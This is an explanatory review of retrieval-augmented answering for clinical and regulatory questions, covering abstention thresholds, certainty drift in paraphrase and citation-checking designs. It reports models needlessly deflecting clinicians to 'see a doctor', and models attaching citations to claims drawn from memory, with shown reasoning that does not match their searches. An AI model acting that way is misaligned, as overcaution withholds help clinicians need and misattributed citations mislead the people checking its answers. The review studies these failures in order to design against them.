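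Retrieval helped a newer large model much more in *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The 639 questions came from published reports of rare cases, which usual guidelines don't cover. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval and up to 82% with retrieved case reports. GPT-5.2 also scored the answers, including its own, though physicians agreed with 93% of a sample of its scores. Models still made many errors even when given the right report, so better search would not have prevented every error.

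### Where retrieval clearly helped

Vollmer and colleagues wrote 50 questions about the oral cancer guideline, which is rated S3, the highest of Germany's quality levels. Five models answered the questions with and without access to the guideline. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the correct one from the guideline and looked for content-level hallucinations, meaning claims that contradict the correct answer or established knowledge, or that contain invented details. The share of answers with such a claim fell from 42% without access to the guideline to 4% with it.

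Accuracy rose by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, with most of the gain in weaker models.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, without and with retrieval | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% and 4% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% and 6% | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% and 4% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% and 4% | 0.30 (not statistically significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% and 2% | 0.36 (not statistically significant) |

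*Retrieval-augmented generation for interpreting clinical laboratory regulations using large language models* (Nanua, Steward and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly good result from Duke University. The system, Raven, answers questions from the part of the US Code of Federal Regulations that covers clinical laboratories. Its responses were complete and correct for 92% of the 88 test questions that the regulation addresses, judged against a pathologist's answers. Most of the weaker responses came from retrieving the wrong text.

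The size and quality of the collection probably explain part of the difference from Kim and colleagues' results. Vollmer and colleagues searched one 156-page guideline, and the top five passages included the right section 92% of the time. PubMed and Wikipedia contain far more text that is about the right subject but doesn't answer the question. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a question about poison ivy retrieved passages about the comic-book character.

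A small collection is not enough, though, as the Zanzibar assistant shows. Its guidelines contained something relevant to 96.5% of the Kenyan questions, but those questions had not been written from the guidelines. In the German study, the questions and correct answers came from the document the system searched. Seventeen of the 50 questions were about details such as the strength of a recommendation, which a model can hardly get right without the guideline. This favours retrieval, but is also a realistic test for a hospital that wants answers from one particular guideline.

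The scoring also differed, with Kim and colleagues relying on medical experts, while the 42% and 4% come from an automated judge. Vollmer and colleagues also asked three surgeons to rate the answers without being told which ones used retrieval, but the surgeons could tell in 98.5% of cases. The judge's scores agreed closely with the surgeons' ratings, so they may reflect any bias the surgeons had. In an earlier round, surgeons found hallucinations in 7.3% of answers from a commercial system with access to the guideline, and in 1.3% to 10% of answers from four models without it. The large reduction therefore depends partly on the judge and its definition of a hallucination.

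For a tool that answers from drug labels or a single regulation, the German and Duke studies are more relevant. A team should still test its own system with real user questions, and compare the same model with and without retrieval.

### When the system should decline to answer

Raven did worse on the 15 questions that its regulation did not address. When evidence is missing, a system should recognise this and decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested abstention with questions about whether drugs can injure the liver. False reassurance about liver injury is dangerous, and a drug may lack published evidence only because it is new.

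The study covered 47 drugs, 25 of them recent or little known. In June 2026, it tested two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, along with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model assessed every drug three times from memory and three times from a packet of PubMed titles and abstracts, producing 1,410 responses. For 38 of the drugs, the packet contained no direct evidence about liver injury.

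When answering from memory, the models declined to assess these 38 drugs in only 5.3% (Qwen) to 33.3% (GPT-5.5) of cases. With the packet, all five declined every time. But the prompt included the number of direct records in the packet and an instruction to abstain if there were none. The result shows that models can follow such a rule reliably, but not that they can recognise missing evidence on their own.

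When answering from memory, every model gave confident low-risk assessments of drugs that reference databases link to liver injury. With the packet, four models gave none and Qwen gave one. Some of the low-risk assessments may have been reasonable, since the databases don't settle every clinical judgement. Two experts reviewed 24 low-risk answers given from memory. One objected to none of them and the other objected to three.

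The rule also made the models decline when evidence existed. A later search found direct evidence in PubMed for 14 of the 47 drugs, but the packets had included it for only nine. For the other five, the models followed the rule and abstained because the earlier search had missed the evidence. A system that declines should therefore report that its search found no direct evidence, without suggesting that none exists or that the drug is safe.

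When the packet contained direct evidence, no model abstained. But Qwen chose a definite risk level in only 25.9% of these responses and otherwise called the risk uncertain, while the other models chose a definite level in 88.9% to 100%. Counting only abstentions would miss this difference.

A system can also decline part of a question. For medicine X, the response should depend on what is in the model's input:

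| Evidence in the input | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The current label gives a maximum dose | State the dose and cite the label |
| The label gives a maximum, but no source gives a figure for frail patients | State the maximum and explain that no source gives a lower figure |
| Only a trial in which patients tolerated 100 mg | Describe the trial without recommending a dose |
| The label and the guideline give different advice | Report both and identify which is the label |
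| Nothing relevant | List the documents searched and report that they gave no answer |

### Choosing a threshold

Often the evidence is neither clearly sufficient nor clearly absent, so the team has to decide how sure the system must be before it answers. Suppose $p$ is the probability that an answer is correct and supported, $W$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $R$ is the cost of declining. Answering is better when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of declining:

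$$(1-p)W < R, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{W}$$

If giving a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as making a clinician look up the dose, the system should answer only when $p$ is above 95%. For a question about which section of a regulation covers record storage, a wrong answer might be only four times as bad as declining to answer, so the threshold falls to 75%.

Estimating $p$ is difficult because a similarity score is not a probability, and a model that states 90% confidence may be right much less often. The team therefore needs test questions with known answers, including some that the collection cannot answer. For each threshold it considers, the team should count the answers given without enough evidence and the refusals made when the evidence was available. Shi and colleagues warn against simply maximising abstention, since a system that always declines makes no false claims but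 is useless.

Refusing too often can do harm in a clinic, where a midwife treating a haemorrhage may get little help from advice to see a doctor. With its original prompt, the Zanzibar assistant gave this kind of response to 32.7% of the Kenyan questions, even though its collection nearly always contained something relevant. Ren rewrote the prompt to address the user as a clinician and to require specific first steps before any referral. Such responses fell to 3.2%, and the share of key facts that the answers included rose from 14% to 28%.

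The share of potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. Across the 312 questions, the prompt change led to about 92 fewer deflections and nine more potentially harmful answers. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how serious the errors are and whether the midwife is likely to notice them. It also depends on the model. With Gemma 3n, an older model of similar size, the same change raised the number of answers the judge rated dangerous from four to 11. With Gemma 4, the number rose from none to one, and a second check found that one to be a false alarm. A team that changes its model therefore needs to test its prompt and threshold again.

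## How source text and model interpretation become mixed

A model given the right passages still has to reword them, and the rewording can change their meaning. The table shows six common changes, again using fictional documents about medicine X.

| Change | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger wording | "Consider a lower dose in frail patients" | "A lower dose is recommended in frail patients" |
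| Merged sources | The label gives a maximum of 50 mg, and the guideline suggests considering less for frail patients | "The maximum is 50 mg, but consider less in frail patients [label]" |
| Dropped condition | "Maximum 50 mg daily for an eGFR of 30 to 44" | "The maximum is 50 mg daily" |
| Filled gap | "Consider a lower dose" | "Consider 25 mg" |
| Unclear citation scope | The label gives the maximum but doesn't mention food | "Take up to 50 mg daily, with food [label]" |
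| Repeated summarizing | "Patients tolerated doses up to 100 mg" | "100 mg was well tolerated", then "100 mg is safe" |

The faulty claim from the original example, "25 mg is recommended in frail patients [label]", combines four of these: stronger wording, a filled gap, merged sources and unclear citation scope. The scope is unclear because the claim shares one marker with the correct claim about 50 mg.

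### Stronger and broader wording

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewriting changes the certainty of a text. Five models paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for patients. Another model compared each rewrite with the original without knowing which was which. Depending on the model and task, the certainty changed in 12.5% to 38.3% of rewrites. In one case, a report mentioned chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

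When paraphrasing radiology sentences, four of the five models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models were not consistently better. Instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty helped only partly, lowering the share of changed paraphrases of scientific findings from 50.6% to 40.1%.

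These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary text, because Belem and colleagues chose half of the radiology sentences for their cautious wording. When models rewrote whole findings sections, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences, though the method used to measure this has been tested less. The study also measured how certain a statement sounds, not how strongly it advises an action, which is how "consider" and "recommended" differ. The results make the error in the medicine X answer more plausible but don't show how common such errors are.

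*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts of clinical notes with clinicians' final versions. Clinicians replaced the AI's wording with less certain wording in 3,440 sections and with more certain wording in 2,516. They made no such edit in about 90% of the 62,811 sections, but they may have overlooked errors in those sections.

An answer can also repeat the main point of its sources but omit the conditions that limit it. The scoring instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treat this as a separate error, to check for after confirming that the sources support the core claim. In one example, the answer is about all patients, but the sources cover only those with early-stage disease. Losing detail can matter as much. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical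 Text Understanding* (2025) counts it as an error to write "antibiotic given" when the record specifies 1 g of ceftriaxone every 24 hours.

### Merged sources, filled gaps and unclear citations

Software that combines documents often groups similar statements, but contradictory statements can also look very similar. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives the example of "30 killed" and "47 killed". Its summarizing system therefore merges two claims only if each implies the other. Without that check, the precision of its merges fell from 90% to 71%. Two versions of a drug label that list different maximum doses would pose the same problem.

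Models may be most likely to fill gaps when a passage contains part of the answer. *LABEL* (2026) tests models on which diseases a drug treats and which rule out its use. Three small models said they lacked information more often when a passage didn't address the question than when it named only the family of diseases. In the latter case, they often chose another disease from that family. The guideline on medicine X is similarly incomplete because it mentions a lower dose without specifying it.

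It can also be unclear which words a citation marker covers. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has citations after the word "novel" and after the title, but none after "three months", the only fact the user asked for. *CoWriter* (2026), which describes a writing tool, addresses this by requiring separate links for parts of a sentence that come from different sources.

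More steps give these changes more chances to occur. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines research systems in which several AI agents search and pass on what they find, and an orchestrator coordinates them and writes the report. The study traces each unsupported sentence to the agent that introduced it. Hallucinations occurred at every stage with a smaller model, but with stronger models the main problem shifted from hallucinations by the other agents to citation errors by the orchestrator. If the orchestrator sees only another agent's notes, a claim can match those notes and still misstate the source, so the final check has to compare the claim with the original passage.

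### How post-rationalization works

With medicine X, post-rationalization, or writing a claim first and finding a citation afterwards, could happen like this:

1. The system gives the model the question and the passage from version 4 of the label.
2. The model writes "50 mg" because it learned that figure in training.
3. The prompt requires a citation, and the label passage shares several words with the sentence.
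4. The model adds "[label]".
5. The clinician opens the label, finds 50 mg and concludes that the answer came from there.

Some systems are designed to write the whole answer and then search for citations. Wallat and colleagues point out that these citations can't show what the model used. When the model writes citations along with the answer, they may reflect what it used, but this isn't guaranteed.

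Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B cite a source. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to find which ones made the model begin a citation. Citation depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state while writing the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the components involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and had little effect on answer accuracy.

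This suggests that citing is partly separate from answering. However, van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not establish how much the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model.

### Testing whether citations follow copied words

The term post-rationalization, as applied to citations, comes from a December 2024 paper by Wallat and colleagues. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained by its developer to give cited answers. After the model answered a question, they copied a short phrase from the answer into another document and asked again. A citation to the altered document suggested that the model was matching words. The model cited the altered document in up to 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was chosen at random.

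Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. The model answered each question from five passages and gave one citation per sentence. Software then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer into a passage that the sentence didn't cite, and the model answered again. If the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage, the citation had followed the copied words.

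In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The software then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

For the control, the model receives the same passages without the copied words. The effect of the copying is the difference between the two citation rates:

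$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0%. The control rate was 0 of 371, so Attr was 14.0 percentage points. The control rate had to be zero because removing the four words restores the original input, and the model's settings make it repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim. On three other sets of questions, Attr was 9.1, 14.8 and 2.9 points.

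The control matters much more when the altered passage already supports another sentence in the answer. The table gives the results for Natural Questions.

| Altered passage | Cited with copied words | Cited without them | Attr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0 points |
| Taken from another question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 10.8 points |
| Already cited elsewhere, counting any citation to it | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |
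| Already cited elsewhere, counting only the matching claim | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 13.0 points |

Across the four question sets, models cited these passages somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers. The control rate was 100%, because the test had selected passages that the original answer already cited, so adding the words made citations less frequent. Without the control, the 79% to 90% rate would look like extremely frequent post-rationalization. Counting only citations for the matching claim gives an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points.

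Wallat and colleagues also reported 55% for documents the answer had already cited for other information, but that figure is hard to interpret without a control. The lack of a control affects their 57% less because the answer had not cited those documents before. However, the 57% counts only answers that repeated the original phrase, and the model and prompt were different, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14%.

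Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded them mainly for correct final answers, and none improved measurably at citing. On Natural Questions, their rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%. The only statistically significant difference on any set was one agent scoring 3.0 points below the original model. The study would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement. Khan and Bhuyan think the agents didn't improve because the reward never depended on whether the citation was right. They suggest penalizing a model during training when its citation follows copied words, but they haven't tried it.

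The test doesn't show how the agents cite in normal use, because they could not run their own searches. Another possible explanation for the results is that a model citing the altered passage is simply following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the copying put some of the claim's words there. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits. All their models have about 7 billion parameters, and the test used general questions and no set of clinical or regulatory documents. The effect also varied fivefold between question sets, so 14% is a poor estimate for a hospital's system.

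### Whether reliance matters when the source agrees

A clinician checking one answer needs to know only whether the label supports the claim, not whether the model relied on the label. The label's maximum is 50 mg whether the model retrieved that figure from the label or produced it from its training data. Human authors also write from memory and look up the reference afterwards.

Reliance on the retrieved documents matters for answers that nobody has checked, since a model that answers from its training data may keep giving the old maximum dose after a label revision. Comparing the answer with the new label would reveal the mismatch, but busy clinicians won't compare every answer. The hospital therefore needs to know whether the system relies on its documents. It can test this before the system goes into use and again after each change of model, but each answer must still be checked for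 support in the documents.

### Changing the source and asking again

To test whether a model relies on the label of medicine X, a tester could change 50 mg to 40 mg in a test copy and repeat the question:

| New answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "40 mg [label]" | The model used the passage |
| "50 mg [label]" | The model answered from training and cited the label anyway |
| "The label gives 40 mg, but this may be an error, as the maximum is 50 mg" | The model used the passage and noticed a conflict |
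| Neither figure | The test is inconclusive |

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six small open models with 800 general questions per model. They replaced a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result kept the original number, which meant they came from the model's memory. In the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, so size was not the only factor.

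In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for other claims, so the presence of a citation didn't show where a claim came from. An automated support checker couldn't distinguish the two groups either. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to choose a citation that agrees with what it wrote. But in this test the cited passage contained a different number from the claim, so the checker was also poor at detecting changed numbers. When the passage and the model's memory agree, as they often do in ordinary use, even a perfect support checker couldn't determine which one the model used.

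An early version of the study's test changed the text of the passages but left the original number in some titles, and these leftover numbers roughly doubled the measured rate. A tester working with drug labels should therefore also change headings, summaries and any context that the system adds to a passage.

Larger changes also made the Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters more likely to keep the original date. It did so in 4.6% of cases when the new date differed by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when it differed by 120 to 200 years. In a drug label, a change from 50 mg to 40 mg resembles a real revision, while a change to 4,000 mg mostly tests how the model handles an implausible source.

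The same model relied on memory more often for facts it already knew. When it could give the number without any documents, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. If this also applies to medicines, a model could be more likely to answer from memory when given a revised label for a widely used drug than when given the label of a new one.

In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model also unexpectedly gave both the altered number and the one from its training, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. This is useful because a clinician can see the conflict and decide how to resolve it.

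Abbas and colleagues tested only claims with numbers, and between 19% and 24% of cases were inconclusive. They also looked for a way to detect claims the model made from memory without changing the source, but at best 45% of flagged claims came from memory. For now, a team has to run the altered-source test on its own system and documents. In Ozturk and Aydiner's trial, all five answers followed the altered source, which is encouraging, but five answers are too few to rule out a rate like those found here.

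### When the rule leaves the decision to a person

Some source texts are deliberately open to interpretation. The guideline on medicine X, for example, doesn't define frailty. Suppose a clinician asks whether its advice on frail patients applies to someone who walks with a stick, and the system answers, "No, this patient is not frail [guideline]". The citation leads to the right sentence, but the judgement that the patient is not frail came from the model.

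When an answer hides its interpretation in this way, it seems to settle a question that the source text left to the prescriber. In *Careful Policy Interpretation with RAG*, presented at the information systems conference AMCIS, Sharma and Hevner (2026) warn about this problem in policies, contracts and compliance documents. Their design turns such documents into structured rules, preserves how binding each rule is, and marks ambiguities instead of resolving them. They tried it on university policies, so its value for clinical guidelines is still unknown.

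*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) explains why a model's interpretation differs from a court's or a guideline committee's. Those bodies have identifiable members and recognizable procedures, and people can challenge their decisions. A model usually offers none of this, and its answer may look final. One example is an older, simpler tool, the US tax agency's online assistant, which asks yes-or-no questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer may rely on the result and later learn that courts disagree about it.

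Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure how often this happens. They also accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. The important distinction is between questions the text settles and those it leaves to someone's judgement. An eGFR of 38 lies between 30 and 44, for example, and an answer that treated this as debatable would only waste the clinician's time.

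*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) proposes a way to find open rules. Several people judge whether a rule permits or prohibits each case in a set, and the more they disagree, the more ambiguous the rule is rated. A hospital could ask several prescribers whether the guideline on medicine X allows the full dose for ten different patients. If they disagree, the system should report that the guideline recommends considering a lower dose in frail patients but doesn't define frailty.

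### Whether displayed reasoning can be trusted

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show it to users. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as the answer, even though a line such as "I checked version 4 and found the dose for frail patients" looks like a record of what happened.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a model's stated reasoning and citations may not show how it reached its answer. Khan and Bhuyan report that, in a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, the written reasoning of two of the search agents they tested did not always match the searches the agents ran, the information they retrieved or the answers they gave. Khan and Bhuyan add that an agent can describe its search correctly and still cite the wrong passage. Van Dort and Heuss reach a similar conclusion by examining the model's internal workings. The citation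 after an answer may come from a parallel process that matches names, even if the model appears to have found the fact, used it and then cited it.

None of this measures how often displayed reasoning is wrong in a clinical RAG system. Wallat and colleagues cite earlier work in which models depended heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

Displayed reasoning can still help a reviewer find errors. If it mentions a dose for frail patients in version 4, the reviewer can open version 4 and see that it gives no such dose. If a step matches the source, the reviewer knows the step is accurate but would still have to change the source to find out whether the answer depended on it.

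## Keeping quotations separate from generated text

A generated sentence can change its source's meaning even when it has a citation. One remedy is to let the model write less of the answer. Designs range from having the model only select source text to having it write everything and attach references.

### Answers made only of source text

The strictest design uses the model only to find text. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, tested it on British clinical guidelines:

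1. The model picks the guideline that fits the question.
2. Software numbers the guideline's lines and gives them to the model.
3. The model selects line numbers, such as 12 to 18.
4. Software looks up those lines and displays them as the answer.

The reader sees only text quoted from the sources, so the model can't change "consider" to "recommended". It can still choose the wrong lines or miss an important one.

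The open model GPT-OSS-120B selected the lines for answers to 96 questions about acute hospital care, and three clinicians from the research team rated the answers. They found 95.8% of the answers relevant and 62.5% "just right" in completeness. Another 8.3% had minor omissions, none had major ones, and about 29% included unnecessary text.

The lack of major omissions may be partly due to the prompt, which told the model to select as many relevant lines as possible and to include a line when in doubt. This made the answers long, averaging 109 words, compared with 45 when the model copied out a minimal set of lines itself. On much longer national guidelines, GPT-5-mini's selections averaged 441 words, which is too long for someone looking up a single dose to read quickly.

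The study also left out tables and flowcharts, where guidelines often put doses. The lines in the hospital guidelines averaged about ten words, so the model could select a rule and miss an exception on the next line. It would be safer for the model to select whole sentences or paragraphs.

For long guidelines, Ive and colleagues also tried having a model draft an answer from memory and then copy guideline sentences that supported, extended or corrected it. With DeepSeek-V3, the results were shorter than those from line selection and contained 96% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 91%. However, a wrong draft could lead the model to copy the wrong sentences. The model also copied the sentences itself, so they were not guaranteed to match the guideline word for word.

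Extracted sentences can read more like an answer if the model writes a short template for them. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, did this for questions about patient records. One step selected sentences, and software inserted them unchanged into a template the model had written. In a public competition, 48.1% of the sentences the system cited were essential according to annotators, and it found 56.8% of all the essential sentences.

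The frame can mislead even when every quotation is exact. One of their example answers begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences from the record. In the third, the wound is healing well, which can't be a reason for the operation. The competition also limited answers to 75 words, so a model rewrote the longer ones, and their wording was no longer guaranteed to be exact.

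### Quotation by reference

Many questions need some explanation as well as source text. Yeung (2024), in *Hallucination-Free RAG*, introduced a way to combine the two called deterministic quoting, which a team developed at the medical device design company Invetech. It works as follows:

1. Software gives every passage a unique reference.
2. The model receives the passages with their references.
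3. The model writes an explanation and marks each quotation with a reference.
4. Software discards the model's version of the quotation and inserts the stored text.
5. If a reference doesn't exist, software rejects the quotation.

The inserted text appears in a blue box, and the model wrote everything outside it. In Invetech's own test of 60 cases, every quotation was exact, but about one in twelve was irrelevant. Hallucinations outside the box fell from 12% with ordinary RAG to 2%, a difference of only about six cases. The test used a GPT-4 model and a private dataset, so it is weak evidence about current systems. However, the lookup works the same way with any model. The line selection in *SafeLLM* is a recent form of this lookup.

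"Exact" here means identical to the stored text, which may differ from the original document. In the tax system described in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, text recognition sometimes distorted numbers in scanned forms. If the same kind of error changed 50 mg to 60 mg in the stored label of medicine X, the blue box would show 60 mg.

The reference must also identify the version. Invetech mentions the difficulty of collections that contain several revisions of one document. If versions 3 and 4 of the label share the reference "Medicine X, Dosage", the software could insert the superseded text. A reference that combines the identifier, version and character range from the passage record avoids this.

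The same method can insert a single value into a sentence. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) supplied data in named fields and prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the field names instead of the values. For medicine X, the model might write "The maximum dose is current_label.max_dose", and software would insert "50 mg daily". If a new label lowers the maximum to 40 mg, the software inserts the new dose, even if the model would still generate 50 mg from its training.

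Three of the researchers judged that more than 99% of the references in summaries of 20 basketball games pointed to the right field. Searching a finished summary for matching values was right only 35% to 46% of the time, probably because different statistics often share the same number. In a separate test, the references made checking about 20% faster.

To use this method for drug labels, someone first has to put the doses and their conditions into fields. Another risk is that the model can calculate with fields and the result keeps its link to the source. This was useful for adding up points in the basketball summaries, but for medicine X, a model could halve the maximum dose and display "25 mg" with a link to the label. A dosing system should therefore forbid such calculations or mark their results as inferences.

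### Choosing the evidence before writing

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, let the model write every sentence but made it choose the evidence first. The model marks relevant pieces of text in the documents and groups them so that each group can become one sentence. It then writes the sentences one at a time, choosing each new sentence $s_{i+1}$ to maximize

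$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_{1:i}, C_{i+1})$$

where $C_{i+1}$ is the group of source pieces for that sentence and $s_{1:i}$ are the sentences already written. The group becomes the sentence's citation. This rules out post-rationalization in the narrow sense, because the citation exists before the sentence.

In tests with an early Gemini model on questions that need long answers, an automated checker found support for 89.3% of sentences from the best version of the method, compared with 49.8% when the model wrote and cited at the same time. The average length of the cited text fell from 2,153 tokens per sentence to 48, and people needed less than half the effort to check it.

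The method did worse at summarizing several documents. The checker found support for 72.8% to 79.5% of sentences, compared with 88.7% for the usual method. Part of this gap may reflect a stricter test, since a long cited text is more likely to contain support somewhere.

Choosing evidence first doesn't stop the model from going beyond it. In the version that relied on prompts, the model still saw the text around the chosen pieces, and it could always draw on its training. A model given only "Consider a lower dose in frail patients" could still write "25 mg is recommended in frail patients" and cite the guideline.

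### Free writing with enforced citations

A system can also let the model write freely and reject any answer that lacks citations. The tax system does this in four steps:

1. Software retrieves passages and declines to answer if the best similarity score is too low.
2. The model answers from the passages and cites a document, page and passage in every paragraph.
3. Software checks that every paragraph has a citation in the right format.
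4. If one doesn't, the model tries again with firmer instructions. After several failures, the system declines to answer.

An independent researcher built the system with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and 298 documents from the US federal tax agency and the tax authorities of California and New York. The evaluation used 55 questions written for the study. A human reviewer judged that the cited text fully supported the claims in 94.5% of cases and found claims without evidence in 1.8%. When the documents contained no answer, the system declined to answer 88% of the time.

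This study tested whether readers could trace claims to their sources, but on a small scale and with one reviewer. One part of the paper describes the review as covering a sample of answers, and another describes it as covering all 55 questions. The paper compares the system with ordinary RAG only in general terms, so the results don't show how much the enforced citations helped.

All accepted answers passed the automatic check, but it covers only the format. It would accept the faulty answer about medicine X, including the 25 mg claim, once the citation was in the right format. Retrying may not help, because the model can keep an unsupported claim and add a citation.

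*AI Co-Scientist for Knowledge Synthesis in Medical Contexts* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026) requires a citation for every sentence. This is stricter, but the rule would have to apply to each claim, because the two claims about medicine X share a sentence.

In *VeriCite* (2025), the model drafts an answer with citations, then decides separately whether each passage helps and extracts the supporting information. However, the extraction prompt specifies a comprehensive answer rather than exact words, so the extracted evidence may be a paraphrase.

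### Citations with exact character ranges

Some model providers offer citation features that return the exact character range of the cited text. Software can use this range to copy the quotation from the stored document, which makes it as reliable as a quotation inserted by reference. The system must save the text it sent to the provider, because the range applies only to that copy. The model still writes the sentence beside the quotation, and that sentence can change the quotation's meaning.

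An exact range can leave out important information. In the passage record for medicine X, characters 18,204 to 18,223 contain "Maximum 50 mg daily" but not "for an eGFR of 30 to 44". Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report that citations to whole sentences or paragraphs can include a lot of irrelevant text, but a single sentence may lack information the reader needs to check the claim. They wrote guidelines for annotators to mark citations that are short but sufficient.

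### Labelling every claim

Any of these designs can be combined with typed output, in which every claim has a label that shows where it came from.

| Label | Meaning | What simple software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The exact words of a source | Whether the words match the stored text |
| Paraphrase | The source's content in other words | Whether the numbers and names appear in the source |
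| Inference | A conclusion from sources or patient data | Whether the listed sources exist |
| Unsupported | A claim with no basis in the sources | Whether it has a citation, which it shouldn't |

The answer about medicine X would then look like this:

| Label | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Maximum 50 mg daily for an eGFR of 30 to 44." | Label, version 4 |
| Inference | The patient's eGFR is 38, so this maximum applies. | Label, version 4, and the clinician's question |
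| Quotation | "Consider a lower dose in frail patients" | Medical society guideline |
| Unsupported | No source gives a 25 mg dose. | None of the three documents |

The last line replaces the model's unsupported claim about 25 mg. Software can search the documents to confirm that the figure is missing, but the result applies only to the documents searched. If the clinician never saw the 25 mg claim, it may be better to write that no source gives a specific lower dose and keep the rejected figure in the log, because mentioning it in the answer would introduce a number that the clinician might remember.

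A model can also mislabel its own text, for example by calling the 25 mg claim a paraphrase, so software should assign the labels wherever it can. It should label text as a quotation only if the text was inserted by lookup, and it should flag for review any paraphrase containing a number that isn't in its source. These rules would catch "25 mg" but not "a lower dose is recommended", which changes only the strength of the source's advice.

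Ive and colleagues tested a related kind of label. The model copied sentences and marked each one as answering the question, adding a required detail or being critical for safety. The clinicians rated 85.4% of these answers very relevant, compared with 69.8% for line selection, but 16.7% of the labelled answers had major omissions. The prompt also required the smallest possible set of sentences, which may explain the omissions better than the labels do. The labels described each sentence's purpose, so the study doesn't show how well models can distinguish a paraphrase from an inference.

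### Systems designed for regulated work

*RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant that researchers from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University and Roche Diagnostics developed for compliance staff at the healthcare company Roche. The assistant combines related text from different parts of a document into one passage and uses a reranker trained on regulatory questions.

The developers evaluated it with 967 questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote from about 139 company documents. Two compliance officers checked a 15% sample. They rated the supporting evidence 4.25 out of 5, but the questions' relevance to real compliance work only 2.89.

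When the system retrieved 15 passages per question, the two improvements together raised the share of statements that the passages supported from 85.2% to 92.5%. The share of questions for which it retrieved the right file rose from 60.3% to 80.4%, but this measure is hard to interpret. The basic system's score fell from 68.8% with three passages to 60.3% with 15, even though retrieving more passages shouldn't make it lose a file it had already found.

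Yang and colleagues present provenance tracking as a feature of RegGuard, but none of their nine measures tests it. A statement counted as supported if any retrieved passage supported it, whether or not the answer cited that passage. Combining text from different places also complicates citation, because a passage made from a definition in the main text and a note in an appendix needs two character ranges.

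Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a more complete design. The model may use only approved sources and must cite one for every claim. A second model, the critic, checks whether the cited text supports the recommendation before the clinician sees it, and a log records every step. They state that they have not built or tested the system. They plan to measure citation accuracy with and without the verification step, then compare the system with an ordinary RAG tool in a study of 50 to 60 clinicians.

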